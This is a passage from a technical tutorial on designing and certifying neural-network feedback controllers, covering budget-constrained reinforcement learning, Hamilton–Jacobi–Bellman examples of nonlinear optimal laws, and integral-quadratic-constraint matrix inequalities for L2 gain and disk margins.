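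In practice the result depends on α. On Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, with α = 0.1, the IP3O paper acknowledges frequent violations, slightly more overall than with the best competing method. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on velocity tasks with α = 0.5 and on the similar Bullet Safety Gymnasium tasks with α = 1. The paper plots the violations but gives no rates. A rate would also mean something different from the percentages in the table, because a run with 20 contacts is within a budget of 25.

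### Learning to reduce the gain

Some methods use the L2 gain itself in training, without a plant model. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), Zhai, Luo and colleagues train a controller network against an adversary network, which chooses disturbances that lower the controller's reward. In plain adversarial training, a strong adversary may keep destabilising the plant, so the controller never learns to stabilise it.

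Their remedy is a third network F, which plays the part of the storage function. At each recorded step the program computes

F(next state) − F(current state) + ½(|r| − λ²|d|),

where λ is now the desired limit on the gain and the reward r serves as the performance output. (F also takes the input as an argument, omitted here.) A positive value means that F grew by more than the supply rate allows. The program subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the objectives of both the controller and the adversary. The penalty steers the controller towards a lower estimated gain and discourages the adversary from disturbances that would destabilise the plant.

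This is not a proof, for several reasons. Zhai and colleagues define the gain through expected values, and their condition has to hold only on average over the states visited in training. The controller with k = 2 would pass such an averaged test when long pulses are rare, even with a storage function that is zero everywhere. Training fits F to estimates of the advantage, which can be negative, but a storage function must be nonnegative. Training also enforces the condition only through a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh.

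The penalty did make the controllers more robust. Zhai and colleagues varied the masses of two body parts of each simulated robot, in 100 combinations, and counted the combinations in which the controller failed less than 2% of the time. The count was 77 for a pendulum, 44 for a double pendulum, 87 for the half-cheetah and 38 for a hopping robot, compared with 73, 41, 83 and 20 for adversarial training without the constraint. A controller trained only in simulation also flew a real quadcopter through two racing gates with loads of up to 99 grams. These tests measure failures and tracking errors, not the L2 gain, and the double-pendulum controller missed the 2% criterion in 56 of the 100 combinations, so the results fall far short of a guarantee.

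### Where a budget fits

Budgets make sense for quantities that matter as totals. Wagner and colleagues give wear and resource use, such as a robot's battery charge, as examples. An operator who pays for fuel over thousands of flights cares about the average, and a worst-case bound would force the controller to save fuel for gusts that rarely come. Paternain and colleagues say that a designer can often state a budget far more easily than a set of weights.

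The other advantage is that the plant can be almost anything a computer can simulate. The observations in Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks contain up to 88 numbers, many of them distances measured by a simulated laser scanner, and the robots bump into objects. Such a system would be difficult to write as a design model for linear matrix inequalities, and perhaps impossible without very large allowances for error.

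A designer who has a design model can use both kinds of constraint. The designer can subtract λ times the fuel consumption from the reward in the hard-constrained problem, and add a multiplier step that raises λ while average consumption is over budget. The duality theorem does not cover this combination, because the search no longer includes all controllers. Average consumption may therefore exceed the budget, but the gain bound holds for every value of λ.

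## Why can a reward that is not quadratic call for a nonlinear controller?

A neural network is harder to train and to certify than a linear controller such as u = −kx, so a designer needs a reason to use the network. Junnarkar and colleagues offer one when they write that a non-quadratic reward may lead to a nonlinear optimal controller, even for a linear time-invariant (LTI) plant. They give no derivation, but small cases can be solved by hand.

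### Linear plant, quadratic cost

Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost, or negative reward, per unit of time, and let V(x) be the smallest total cost that any controller can achieve from the state x. V is called the value function. Suppose the controller applies an input u for a short time h and acts optimally afterwards. The total is then about ℓ(x, u)h + V(x + x'h), and the best u makes it equal to V(x). Subtracting V(x), dividing by h and letting h shrink gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

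0 = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V'(x) · x' ].

The slope V'(x) is how fast the future cost rises as the state x moves further out. The best input balances its own cost against the future cost it avoids.

For the plant x' = x + u with cost u², doubling the starting state and every input doubles the whole trajectory, because the plant is linear. The total cost then quadruples, because the cost is quadratic, so V must have the form px². The bracket becomes u² + 2px(x + u), which is smallest at u = −px, and the equation reduces to 2p − p² = 0. The root p = 0 gives u = 0, so the controller never acts. The root p = 2 gives u = −2x and a cost of 2 from x(0) = 1, the same as the best stabilising k found earlier.

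That earlier calculation compared only values of k. For any input at all that brings x to zero,

∫u² dt = 2x(0)² + ∫(u + 2x)² dt,

because the difference between the two integrals is the total change in 2x². The last integral is never negative, and it vanishes only when u = −2x. No nonlinear controller can do better.

The same steps work with many states. For x' = Ax + Bu and cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are positive definite, the value function is xᵀPx for some matrix P. Its gradient 2Px is linear in x, and so is the optimal input, u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. If the controller measures the whole state, white noise acting on the plant raises the cost but does not change this control law.

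### Changing only the cost

The plant x' = u is simple enough to solve for other costs.

- With cost x² + u², the bracket x² + u² + V'u is smallest at u = −V'/2. This leaves x² = u², so u = −x.
- With cost x⁴ + u², the same step leaves x⁴ = u². The optimal law is u = −x|x|.
- With cost x² + u⁴, the bracket is smallest where V' = −4u³. This leaves x² = 3u⁴, so u = −sign(x)|x|^(1/2)/3^(1/4), or about 0.76√|x| towards zero.

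| Distance from target | Push, cost x² + u² | Push, cost x⁴ + u² | Push, cost x² + u⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 7.6 |

The quartic state cost penalises large errors heavily and small ones hardly at all. Its optimal law brings x from 10 to 1 in 0.9 time units, but takes 9 to get from 1 to 0.1 and 90 to get from 0.1 to 0.01. The linear law takes 2.3 for each of these steps. A quartic input cost has the opposite effect, because it penalises strong pushes heavily and weak ones hardly at all. The controller brings x back slowly from far away but pushes relatively hard near the target, and x reaches exactly zero after 2.63√|x(0)| time units.

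Neither nonlinear law has a finite L2 gain. With u = −x|x|, a steady disturbance of 0.01 makes the state settle at 0.1, ten times the disturbance, and this ratio grows without limit as the disturbance gets weaker. The square-root law fails for strong disturbances, since a steady disturbance of 7.6 drives the state to 100.

### Adding the gain requirement

For the plant x' = x + u + d, consider memoryless laws u = −f(x) that always push the state towards zero. The L2 gain is at most 0.5 exactly when f(x)/x is at least 3 at every nonzero x. If the ratio is at least 3 everywhere, the proof for u = −kx still applies, with f(x)/x in place of k. If it is below 3 at some x, a disturbance smaller than 2|x| can hold the state there for as long as we like, which brings the ratio of energies above 0.5.

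Let the cost be x⁴ + u². Without the requirement, the HJB equation gives u = −x(1 + √(1 + x²)), so the push per unit of x is about 2 near the target and passes 3 at |x| = √3. The requirement raises this ratio to 3 where |x| < √3 and leaves the law unchanged elsewhere. The result is the best memoryless law that meets the requirement, because at each x, the further the push exceeds its unconstrained optimum, the higher the cost per unit of distance travelled.

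| Controller | Cost from x(0) = 1 | Cost from x(0) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −3x | 2.38 | 1,475 |
| u = −8.14x | 4.68 | 814 |
| Nonlinear law | 2.38 | 776 |

All three controllers meet the requirement. Each linear controller is the best linear one for one starting state but does badly from the other. The nonlinear controller matches or beats both. But if runs start from 1 and 10 equally often, the starts from 10 dominate the average, and the nonlinear controller saves only about 5% compared with the best single k.

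Control engineers studied nonlinear feedback laws long before neural network controllers existed. *Optimal nonlinear feedback control derived from quartic and higher-order performance criteria* (Bass and Webber, 1966) solved the HJB equation in closed form for certain costs. It showed that quartic terms in the state lead to cubic feedback, and sixth-degree terms to fifth-degree feedback. The exact form depends on the whole cost. For example, on the plant x' = u, the optimal control is u = −x − x³ for the cost x² + 2x⁴ + x⁶ + u², but u = −x|x| for the cost x⁴ + u².

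Their solution V also proves stability, because it decreases along every trajectory. Bass and Webber recommended still higher powers to limit the state. With the cost x²⁰ + u², the push is |x|¹⁰, which is 0.001 at a distance of 0.5 and 58 at 1.5, so it acts almost like a wall at 1. Bass and Webber reported much less overshoot than with optimal linear control, but only in a single numerical application.

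### Limits, fuel, failures and noise

Powers of x and u are convenient for hand calculation, but real control problems depart from the linear-quadratic case in other ways.

Actuator limits can make the optimal law nonlinear. If |u| can be at most 1, the optimal law for x' = u with cost x² + u² is −x cut off at ±1. Alberto Bemporad and colleagues showed in 2002 that, for discrete-time linear plants with quadratic cost and linear limits on states and inputs, the optimal law is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into flat-sided regions, each with its own formula "matrix times state plus constant". A network can represent some of these laws exactly. For example, with the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the cut-off law is 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1). On the unstable plant x' = x + u + d, however, the same limit rules out any finite gain, because once a disturbance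 has pushed x past 1, no permitted input can bring it back.

Fuel use is often proportional to the size of a correction, |u|, rather than to its square. Suppose a spacecraft at position x has a target at 0 and makes one correction u, chosen to minimise (x + u)² + |u|. If |x| is at most 0.5, the best correction is zero. Otherwise, the best correction stops 0.5 short of the target, because going further would add more to the fuel term |u| than it would take off the error term (x + u)². This dead zone makes the best controller nonlinear, since a linear controller that makes no correction for small x makes none for large x either.

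Rewards that stop at a safety violation, the example in the 2022 paper by Junnarkar and colleagues, make the best push rise steeply near the limit. Let x' = u plus white noise of intensity σ², and let the controller earn 1 − u² per unit of time until |x| reaches 1, and nothing afterwards. The noise adds the term ½σ²V'' to the HJB equation, and the solution for σ² above 2/π is

u = −tan(x/σ²).

With σ² = 0.7, the push is 0.14 at x = 0.1, 0.87 at x = 0.5 and 3.4 at x = 0.9. A linear controller with the same slope at the centre would give a push of only 1.3 at x = 0.9.

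Even with a quadratic cost, noise can also make the best law nonlinear if the controller doesn't see the state directly. Suppose x is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the sensor reads y = x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the cost is (x + u)². The best input u is minus the expected value of x given the reading, which is −tanh(y). Its average cost is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the best linear law, −y/2. If x were Gaussian too, the best law would be linear.

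Limited memory can also call for a nonlinear controller. Hans Witsenhausen gave a counterexample in 1968, and *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) explains that it has a nonclassical information pattern, in which a controller lacks some of the earlier measurements. The controllers that minimise an expected quadratic cost may then be nonlinear even though the plant is linear. A memoryless network that receives only part of the state also lacks earlier measurements, so the best controller for it may be nonlinear too.

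### When the best law stays linear

A non-quadratic cost doesn't always lead to a nonlinear law. One exception is the expected value of exp(θ∫(x² + u²) dt) with θ > 0, which gives extra weight to the most expensive runs. David Jacobson showed in 1973 that with Gaussian noise the optimal law for such a cost is linear. For x' = u plus white noise of intensity σ², it is

u = −x/√(1 − 2θσ²).

Raising θ makes the controller push harder, but the control law stays linear. At θσ² = 3/8, the controller pushes twice as hard as it would under the ordinary quadratic law. No solution exists once θσ² reaches 1/2.

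Smooth costs are also approximately quadratic near the target if their second derivatives there are positive. With cost x² + x⁴ + u² on the plant x' = u, the optimal law is −x√(1 + x²), which differs from the linear law −x by 0.5% at x = 0.1 and by 41% at x = 1. If disturbances are so weak that |x| rarely exceeds 0.1, a nonlinear controller improves on the linear one by almost nothing. This argument doesn't cover x⁴ + u², which has no quadratic term in x, or fuel costs, which have a kink at zero.

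### Does the gain requirement itself favour nonlinear control?

A known linear plant does not need a nonlinear controller if the only aim is the smallest L2 gain. *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants* (1986) shows that nonlinear and time-varying controllers do no better than linear ones for this aim.

*Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) gives an idea of why a linear controller can be enough when the cost is quadratic. Its proof concerns a related worst-case measure, regret, which is the cost in excess of what a controller that knew all future disturbances would incur. That ideal controller prepares for disturbances before they arrive, which no real controller can do, linear or not. For disturbances still to come, every real controller misses all of this preparation. The largest resulting loss equals the regret of the best linear controller, so a nonlinear controller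 cannot do better on this measure.

The 1986 result no longer holds if the controller must also cope with an uncertain plant. Suppose the actuator may be wired backwards, so that the plant is either x' = x + u or x' = x − u. The controller u = −kx stabilises the first plant only if k > 1 and the second only if k < −1, so no single k works for both. Adding memory to a linear time-invariant controller doesn't help, because the characteristic polynomials of the two loops have opposite values at s = 1, and both values would have to be positive for both loops to be stable. A nonlinear controller can apply a test input, measure which way it moves the state, and choose the sign of k accordingly.

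But it matters how the designer describes the uncertainty. Savkin and Petersen (1996), in *Robust H∞ Control of Uncertain Systems with Structured Uncertainty*, described it by an integral quadratic constraint. For their class of plants, if nonlinear output feedback can guarantee stability and a given level of disturbance attenuation, so can linear output feedback. Such a description can remove the advantage of nonlinear control, as it does for the backwards actuator if the only constraint is that the actuator's output has no more energy than the command. That constraint allows both signs, but it also allows an actuator that does nothing, and no controller can stabilise the plant with that. Junnarkar and colleagues also describe plant uncertainty by integral quadratic constraints, so in their setting the reason to use a nonlinear controller is probably more the reward than the requirement.

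Rangan (1997), in *Multiobjective H-infinity Problems*, proved that linear control is as good as nonlinear control under several gain limits at once, if the limits are on the incremental gain. This is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the disturbance that caused it. It is a stricter measure than the L2 gain, which compares each disturbance only with no disturbance, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the same is true for the L2 gain.

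The starting state also matters, because the L2 gain assumes the loop starts at rest. In *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings minimised the worst-case quadratic cost over a finite horizon, for a disturbance with a fixed amount of energy. For starting states in a region around zero, the optimal law is the linear one that minimises the gain. Outside that region it is nonlinear, and for very large starting states it approaches the ordinary linear-quadratic law.

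In a one-step example, let the next state be x + u + w, where x is the current state, u is the input and w is a disturbance with |w| at most s. Let the cost be u² plus the square of the next state. For 0 ≤ x ≤ s, the best input against the worst w is −x, which cancels the current state. For x > s, it is −(x + s)/2, which is close to −x/2, the best input with no disturbance, when x is much larger than s.

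### Quadratic reward with a gain limit

The remaining combination is a quadratic reward with a hard gain limit, known in control theory as mixed H2/H-infinity control. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) studies it in discrete time for a controller that sees the current and past disturbances. If the ordinary quadratic optimum satisfies the limit, it is also the solution. Otherwise, as Alexandre Megretski had proved earlier, the best LTI controller has infinite order, so no finite number of memory states can reproduce it exactly. The paper gives a formula for this controller in terms of finitely many parameters and shows how to approximate it with a controller of any chosen order.

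Many designers avoid this difficulty by minimising an upper bound on the quadratic cost. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) notes that a linear controller without memory is then enough if it measures the full state. In the usual version of this problem, the bound is the same as the exponential cost that Jacobson studied, which has a built-in gain limit.

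Malik and colleagues compare only LTI controllers, and the upper bound is a different objective, so neither result shows whether a nonlinear controller could do better on the true quadratic cost. A nonlinear controller can do better in the one-state example with cost u². The best memoryless law within the gain limit of 0.5 is u = −3x, which has a cost of 2.25 from x(0) = 1. The nonlinear controller has a memory b that starts at x(0)² and falls at the rate x². It applies −2x as long as b is at least x²/2, and switches permanently to −3x if b drops below that.

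Without disturbances, the controller never switches, so the cost is 2, the lowest possible. When the loop starts at rest, b is zero and the controller applies −3x as soon as a disturbance moves the state, so the gain is 0.5. Using b as the storage function before the switch and x²/2 afterwards proves dissipativity from every starting state. An LTI controller that starts with an empty memory can't achieve both this cost and this gain, because the only one with a cost of 2 is u = −2x, whose gain is 1. The 11% reduction in cost comes from treating an initial error differently from one caused by a disturbance.

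Other requirements can favour nonlinear laws because these can need less memory. One example is a limit on the peak of the output relative to the peak of the disturbance, which control theorists call l1 control. Huang and James report that the solutions found by linear programming can need infinitely many memory states, while other researchers have found nearly optimal nonlinear laws that need no memory if the controller measures the state.

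### Which nonlinear controllers?

These examples justify searching beyond linear controllers, but the nonlinear controller need not be a neural network. Bass and Webber used polynomials, and a table of inputs would be enough for a plant with one or two states.

The networks that Junnarkar and colleagues train include a direct linear path from the measurement and the memory to the input, so setting the weights on the activation functions to zero leaves an ordinary linear controller. The best such network therefore earns at least as much reward as the best linear controller with the same number of memory states, as long as the method for proving the requirement also works for that linear controller. Training may still stop at a worse network.

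The activation functions also restrict which control laws a network can represent. The output of a feedforward network of tanh or ReLU units grows at most linearly for large inputs, so the network can approximate u = −x|x| over a bounded range of states but not everywhere. It also cannot reproduce the square-root law exactly, because that law is infinitely steep at zero. Whether such errors matter depends on the states the plant visits and the reward there. Experiments are needed to measure how much a trained network gains over a good linear controller, and the exact optimum in the quartic example gained only 5%.

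## How can an input-output requirement be checked for a neural network controller?

For the controller u = −kx, a few lines of algebra were enough to bound the L2 gain. A trained network has too many weights to do this by hand, so the proof must take a form that a solver can search for. The usual approach is to look for a quadratic storage function and replace each activation function with an inequality that its input and output always satisfy.

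### Storage functions and supply rates

Jan Willems set out the theory behind the dissipativity constraint in 1972. When the storage function S is smooth, the constraint requires S' ≤ s(d, e) at every moment, where s is the supply rate. In an electrical circuit, S could be the energy in the capacitors and coils, and s would be the power flowing in.

Junnarkar and colleagues use storage functions of the form xᵀPx, where P is positive semidefinite, and supply rates that are quadratic in d and e. The table gives three common requirements and what each means for the one-state example, x' = x + u + d with e = x and u = −kx.

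| Requirement | Supply rate | Condition on k |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (with d = 0) | 0 | k ≥ 1 |
| Passivity | de | k ≥ 1 |
| L2 gain of at most γ | γ²d² − e² | k ≥ 3 for γ = 0.5 |

For stability, P must also be positive definite. (At k = 1 the state stays where it is, so the loop is stable but not asymptotically stable.)

Passivity is useful when the loop will be connected to other systems. A passive loop cannot give out more energy than it initially stored plus what it has received. Suppose the output e₁ of one passive system drives a second, and the second system's output e₂, with its sign flipped, drives the first. Their supply rates are −e₂e₁ and e₁e₂, which cancel, so the sum of the two storage functions never grows. The designer of one system only needs to know that the other is passive.

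### The gain bound as a two-by-two matrix

With k = 3 the closed loop is x' = −2x + d. Take S = px² with p ≥ 0, so that S' = 2px(−2x + d). For a gain of at most 0.5, the condition S' ≤ 0.25d² − x² becomes

(1 − 4p)x² + 2pxd − 0.25d² ≤ 0 for all x and d.

Equivalently, the matrix with rows (1 − 4p, p) and (p, −0.25) must be negative semidefinite. Both diagonal entries must therefore be at most zero, and the determinant must be at least zero. The determinant is

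0.25(4p − 1) − p² = −(p − ½)²,

so the condition holds only for p = ½. With that value, the left side of the inequality is −(x − d/2)². It is zero when x = d/2, which is where the state settles under a constant disturbance, and this is why long pulses come closest to the limit.

No p works at k = 2, only one works at k = 3, and any p between about 0.19 and 1.31 works at k = 4. At k = 3, rounding may cause a numerical solver to report that there is no solution, so it helps to leave some slack.

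The test is essentially exact for any linear closed loop. If the loop is asymptotically stable and its gain is strictly below the limit, a quadratic storage function exists that proves it. The difficulty with a neural network controller is that it makes the loop nonlinear.

### Separating the activation functions

The only nonlinear parts of a network are its activation functions. Collect all their inputs in a vector v and all their outputs in a vector w. For a controller with memory m and measurement y, the rate of change m', the vector v and the control input u are then linear functions of m, w and y, and

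w = φ(v).

Junnarkar and colleagues call this form a recurrent implicit neural network (RINN). It is recurrent because it has memory, and implicit because v may depend on w, which in turn depends on v.

Ordinary feedforward networks fit the same form. Consider a controller for the one-state plant with two hidden layers of one tanh unit each, plus a direct linear path:

w₁ = tanh(x), w₂ = tanh(w₁), u = −4x + w₂.

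The inputs of the two units are v₁ = x and v₂ = w₁, so the matrix that multiplies w in the formula for v has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Its entries on and above the diagonal are zero because each layer depends only on earlier ones, which also means a computer can evaluate the units in order.

If the matrix has other nonzero entries, the equation for w may have several solutions. For a single unit, w = tanh(aw + y) has exactly one solution for every y if a is below 1, but with a = 2 and y = 0 it has three, at 0 and about ±0.96. For larger networks, Junnarkar and colleagues use a sufficient condition for a unique solution, which is that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes ΛD + DᵀΛ − 2Λ negative definite, where D is the matrix from w to v. For the single unit, this condition reduces to a < 1.

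Offsets in the network (b₀ and b₁ in the first example) can move the equilibrium away from zero. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar and colleagues leave these offsets out.

### Replacing the curve with a sector

The output of a tanh or ReLU unit always lies between 0 and its input. In one inequality,

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Control engineers say that such a function lies in the sector from 0 to 1, because its graph lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v. More generally, a function lies in the sector from α to β if (w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0. The sector inequality is quadratic in v and w, like the condition on the storage function, so we can add the two inequalities.

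The two-layer controller shows how the proof works. Its closed loop is x' = −3x + w₂ + d. Take S = ½x², as for k = 3, so S' = −3x² + xw₂ + xd. Adding the two sector inequalities and subtracting the supply rate gives

S' + w₁(x − w₁) + w₂(w₁ − w₂) − (0.25d² − x²)
= −(x − d/2)² − ½(x − w₁)² − ½(w₁ − w₂)² − ½(x − w₂)².

The right side is never positive and the two sector terms on the left are never negative, so dropping those terms leaves S' ≤ 0.25d² − x². This proves that the gain is at most 0.5. The proof does not use the exact shape of tanh, so it also holds if ReLU units replace the tanh ones, or if the activation functions change over time within the sector.

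### The general matrix inequality

The same steps work for larger systems. Let x now stand for the plant state and the controller's memory together, and let w collect the outputs of the activation functions and of any nonlinear or uncertain block in the plant. The closed loop is

x' = Ax + B₁w + B₂d
v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂d
e = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂d,

where w depends on v through a block Δ. Junnarkar and colleagues assume that Δ satisfies an integral quadratic constraint (IQC),

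∫₀ᵀ (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) dt ≥ 0 for every T ≥ 0,

where (v, w) is the column vector that stacks v on top of w. The matrix M contains the sector inequalities, each with its own nonnegative weight. For one tanh unit it has rows (0, 1) and (1, −2), which gives 2w(v − w). The supply rate is (d, e)ᵀX(d, e) for a matrix X chosen by the designer.

Their Lemma 2 states that the closed loop is dissipative if there are a positive semidefinite P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

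N + λFᵀMF − GᵀXG ≤ 0.

The blocks of these matrices are as follows.

- N has rows (AᵀP + PA, PB₁, PB₂), (B₁ᵀP, 0, 0) and (B₂ᵀP, 0, 0).
- F has rows (C₁, D₁₁, D₁₂) and (0, I, 0), so it turns (x, w, d) into (v, w).
- G has rows (0, 0, I) and (C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂), so it turns (x, w, d) into (d, e).

The proof has three steps.

1. Multiply the matrix on both sides by the signals (x, w, d) at time t. The term with N becomes 2xᵀPx', which is the rate of change of xᵀPx. The other two terms become λ(v, w)ᵀM(v, w) and minus the supply rate. Their sum is at most zero.
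2. Integrate from 0 to T. The growth of xᵀPx, plus λ times the IQC integral, is then at most the integral of the supply rate.
3. Drop the IQC term, which is never negative. What remains is the definition of dissipativity, with S = xᵀPx.

For a fixed controller, A and the other system matrices are known. The unknowns are P and the weights, which enter linearly (λ can be absorbed into the weights in M), so the condition is an LMI. In the pendulum experiment, the plant and the controller have two states each, so P has ten independent entries. Each of the 16 activation functions adds one weight, for a total of 26 unknowns. Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic grows as the fourth power of the number of activation functions when that number is large, so doubling it multiplies the arithmetic by about 16. If the controller's parameters are also unknown, they multiply P and the weights,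 and the condition is no longer linear, so training needs a change of variables.

### Nonlinear and uncertain plants

Plants often contain a nonlinear term as well. Gravity acts on the pendulum in proportion to sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. Junnarkar and colleagues bound the sine as they bound tanh, using the sector from 0 to 1. This bound holds only for angles between −π and π, so the proof covers a trajectory only while the angle stays in that range.

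The sector also describes gravity crudely, since its lower edge corresponds to no gravity at all. Limiting the pendulum to a smaller range of angles gives a tighter sector. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, assume that a similar pendulum stays within 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees. The gap θ − sin θ then lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087, so gravity is within 9% of its linear approximation.

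An uncertain block has no known formula, but a bound on its gain is enough for the check. If the L2 gain of Δ is at most 0.1, as in the model of the flexible rod, then the integral of 0.01v² − w² up to any time T is never negative. This bounds the block's output energy, but 0.01v² − w² can still be negative at some moments because the block may have memory and keep producing output after its input stops.

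Suppose the one-state design model includes such a block with a gain of at most 0.5, so that x' = x + w + u + d with w = Δ(x). With k = 3.5 and S = ½x²,

S' + (0.25x² − w²) − (0.25d² − x²) = −(x/2 − w)² − (x − d/2)².

The integral of the first bracket is never negative, so the gain from d to e is again at most 0.5. The earlier calculation gave the same k for a constant coefficient of up to 1.5 in place of 1. The new proof also covers time-varying coefficients and modelling errors that have their own dynamics.

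Models are often good for slow signals but poor for fast ones, and a single gain bound applies equally to both. A dynamic IQC can describe this difference by passing v and w through linear filters before forming the quadratic expression. Junnarkar and colleagues add the filters' states to the loop's state and then apply the same matrix inequality, so the storage function also depends on the filters' states.

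### What a failed check means

A solution to the matrix inequality proves that the controller meets the requirement, but a controller may still meet it when no solution exists. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) describes this conservatism as a drawback of using quadratic constraints to obtain linear matrix inequalities (LMIs).

Consider the one-state plant with

u = −3x − tanh(2x) + tanh(x).

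Since tanh(2x) is at least as far from zero as tanh(x), this controller pushes at least as hard as u = −3x, and its gain is at most 0.5. But the sector inequalities constrain the two units separately, so they allow the first to output 0 while the second outputs x. The controller then becomes u = −2x, which has a gain of 1. Any proof based on these inequalities must also cover that controller, so it cannot establish a gain below 1.

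The proof works with an inequality that links the two units. The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so the difference between the two units' outputs lies between 0 and the difference between their inputs, which is x. The controller's output is therefore −3x minus a value between 0 and x. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* uses incremental constraints like this one, which compare the outputs at two different inputs.

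Yin and colleagues also use the slope, but to relate each unit's output at one time step to its output at the next. These "off-by-one" IQCs describe the activation functions more tightly. However, each activation function adds one state to the analysis, which makes P larger and the computation slower.

Yin and colleagues say the sector from 0 to 1 is often too coarse for stability analysis. Suppose, for example, that an unstable plant has the controller u = −4 tanh(x), with no direct linear path. The sector allows tanh(x) to be replaced by 0, which leaves the plant without control, so the check must fail. This loop is not stable from every starting state, because a control input of at most 4 cannot bring x back from 5. But it is stable from starting states between −2 and 2. In that range tanh(x) lies between 0.48x and x, so the controller pushes x towards 0 with an input of at least 1.93|x|,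 and the state shrinks.

Yin and colleagues apply this argument to larger networks in discrete time. They choose a limit for the inputs of the first layer and work out the limits it implies for later layers, which gives a tighter sector for each unit. A solver then searches for a matrix P such that xᵀPx falls at every step while the inputs stay within these limits, and the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside them. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then never leaves it and converges to the equilibrium. Tighter limits give tighter sectors but leave less room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. They demonstrated the method on a pendulum controller with two layers of 32 tanh units, trained by policy gradient without a stability constraint. They also allow offsets in the network by centring each sector on the unit's input and output at equilibrium.

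The check can also fail because the storage function is restricted to be quadratic. For example, the proof for the switching controller used the controller's memory b as the storage function before the switch, and b is not a quadratic function of the state. When a check fails, a designer can try a tighter description of the nonlinearities, a different kind of storage function, or a branch-and-bound method, which splits the state space into small regions.

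### Certifying a disk margin

The same matrix inequality can certify how much error in the control input a loop tolerates. Control engineers traditionally express this tolerance as a gain margin and a phase margin. The gain margin is the range of constant factors that can multiply the input without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the largest phase shift the loop tolerates. Time delays commonly cause such shifts.

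Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, explain why these two margins can mislead. A real plant differs from its model in gain and phase at once, while each margin varies only one of them. One of their examples stays stable when the gain alone rises by a factor of up to 3.6, or the phase alone shifts by up to 29 degrees. Yet a 23% rise in gain together with a 23-degree lag brings it to the edge of instability. Training a neural network is a form of automated design over a rich class of controllers, and Seiler and colleagues warn that such design can improve both margins while making the loop less robust to combined errors.

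A disk margin covers the combined errors. It multiplies the input by a complex factor

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α.

The size of f is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase. α sets how large the errors may be, and the skew σ sets the balance between increases and decreases in gain. With σ = 0, the gain may rise or fall by the same factor. For α = 0.5, the gain may be multiplied by any factor from 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 to 2.5/1.5 = 1.67 if the phase is exact, and the phase may shift by up to 28 degrees if the gain is exact. The loop must also tolerate every combination of gain and phase changes inside the disk.

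For a linear loop with one input, a formula gives the largest α. In the one-state example with σ = 0, it is 2(k − 1)/(k + 1). The controller with k = 3 therefore has a disk margin of 1, which corresponds to gains from 1/3 to 3. The lower limit agrees with the earlier result that this loop can lose up to two thirds of its control input. The upper limit is conservative, because this loop remains stable however much the gain rises.

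This formula relies on frequency responses, which a nonlinear controller doesn't have. In the paper on stability margins, Junnarkar and colleagues therefore write the error as a feedback block. Let q be the input that the controller commands. The plant receives u = q + w, where

v = q + ½(1 + σ)w and w = Δ(v).

If Δ multiplies v by a constant δ, then u is f times q, which matches the definition of the disk. Δ can also be nonlinear or time-varying, as long as its L2 gain is below α. Any such Δ satisfies the IQC with α²v² − w². The supply rate is zero because the requirement is now stability. A positive definite P that satisfies the matrix inequality proves that the network has the disk margin.

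In the one-state example with k = 3, σ = 0 and α = 1, we have x' = −2x + w and v = −3x + ½w. The storage function 3x² works, because

S' + v² − w² = −3(x − ½w)²,

so the method certifies the largest possible α for this loop. For a network, Junnarkar and colleagues suggest finding the largest α that passes by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The result is a lower bound on the true margin, since a failed check at a higher α proves nothing.

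### Margins in aviation

Margins suit aviation because an aircraft never matches its model exactly. Junnarkar and colleagues state that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules include gain and phase margins, but they cite all of Part 25, the airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, rather than a specific section.

One section of it, 25.629, does require a margin, but of a different kind. According to the copy of the rule published by CustomsMobile, flight tests must demonstrate "a proper margin of damping" at all speeds up to the highest that the manufacturer demonstrates in a dive. The FAA's guidance on complying with the section, *AC 25.629-1C*, includes a chart of the minimum required aeroelastic stability margin (aeroelastic effects arise when air loads bend the structure). A disk margin for the controller would not by itself satisfy such a rule, because it does not directly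 measure damping at each speed.

Spaceflight practice is closer to what the method certifies. For the rigid-body motion of a launch vehicle's nominal model, a NASA technical bulletin gives targets of 6 decibels of gain margin (a factor of 2) and 30 degrees of phase margin. With σ = 0, a disk margin of α = 2/3 guarantees both, since it allows gains from 0.5 to 2 and phase shifts of up to 37 degrees. In their flexible-rod experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues required only α = 0.353, which guarantees about 3 decibels and 20 degrees.

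## How can training be kept inside the set of certified controllers?

A reinforcement learning step changes the controller to raise the reward, and the new controller may fail the certification check. One remedy is to replace it with the nearest controller that passes. A solver can find that controller reliably if the controllers that pass form a convex set, but the matrix inequality contains products of controller and certificate parameters, which generally make the set nonconvex.

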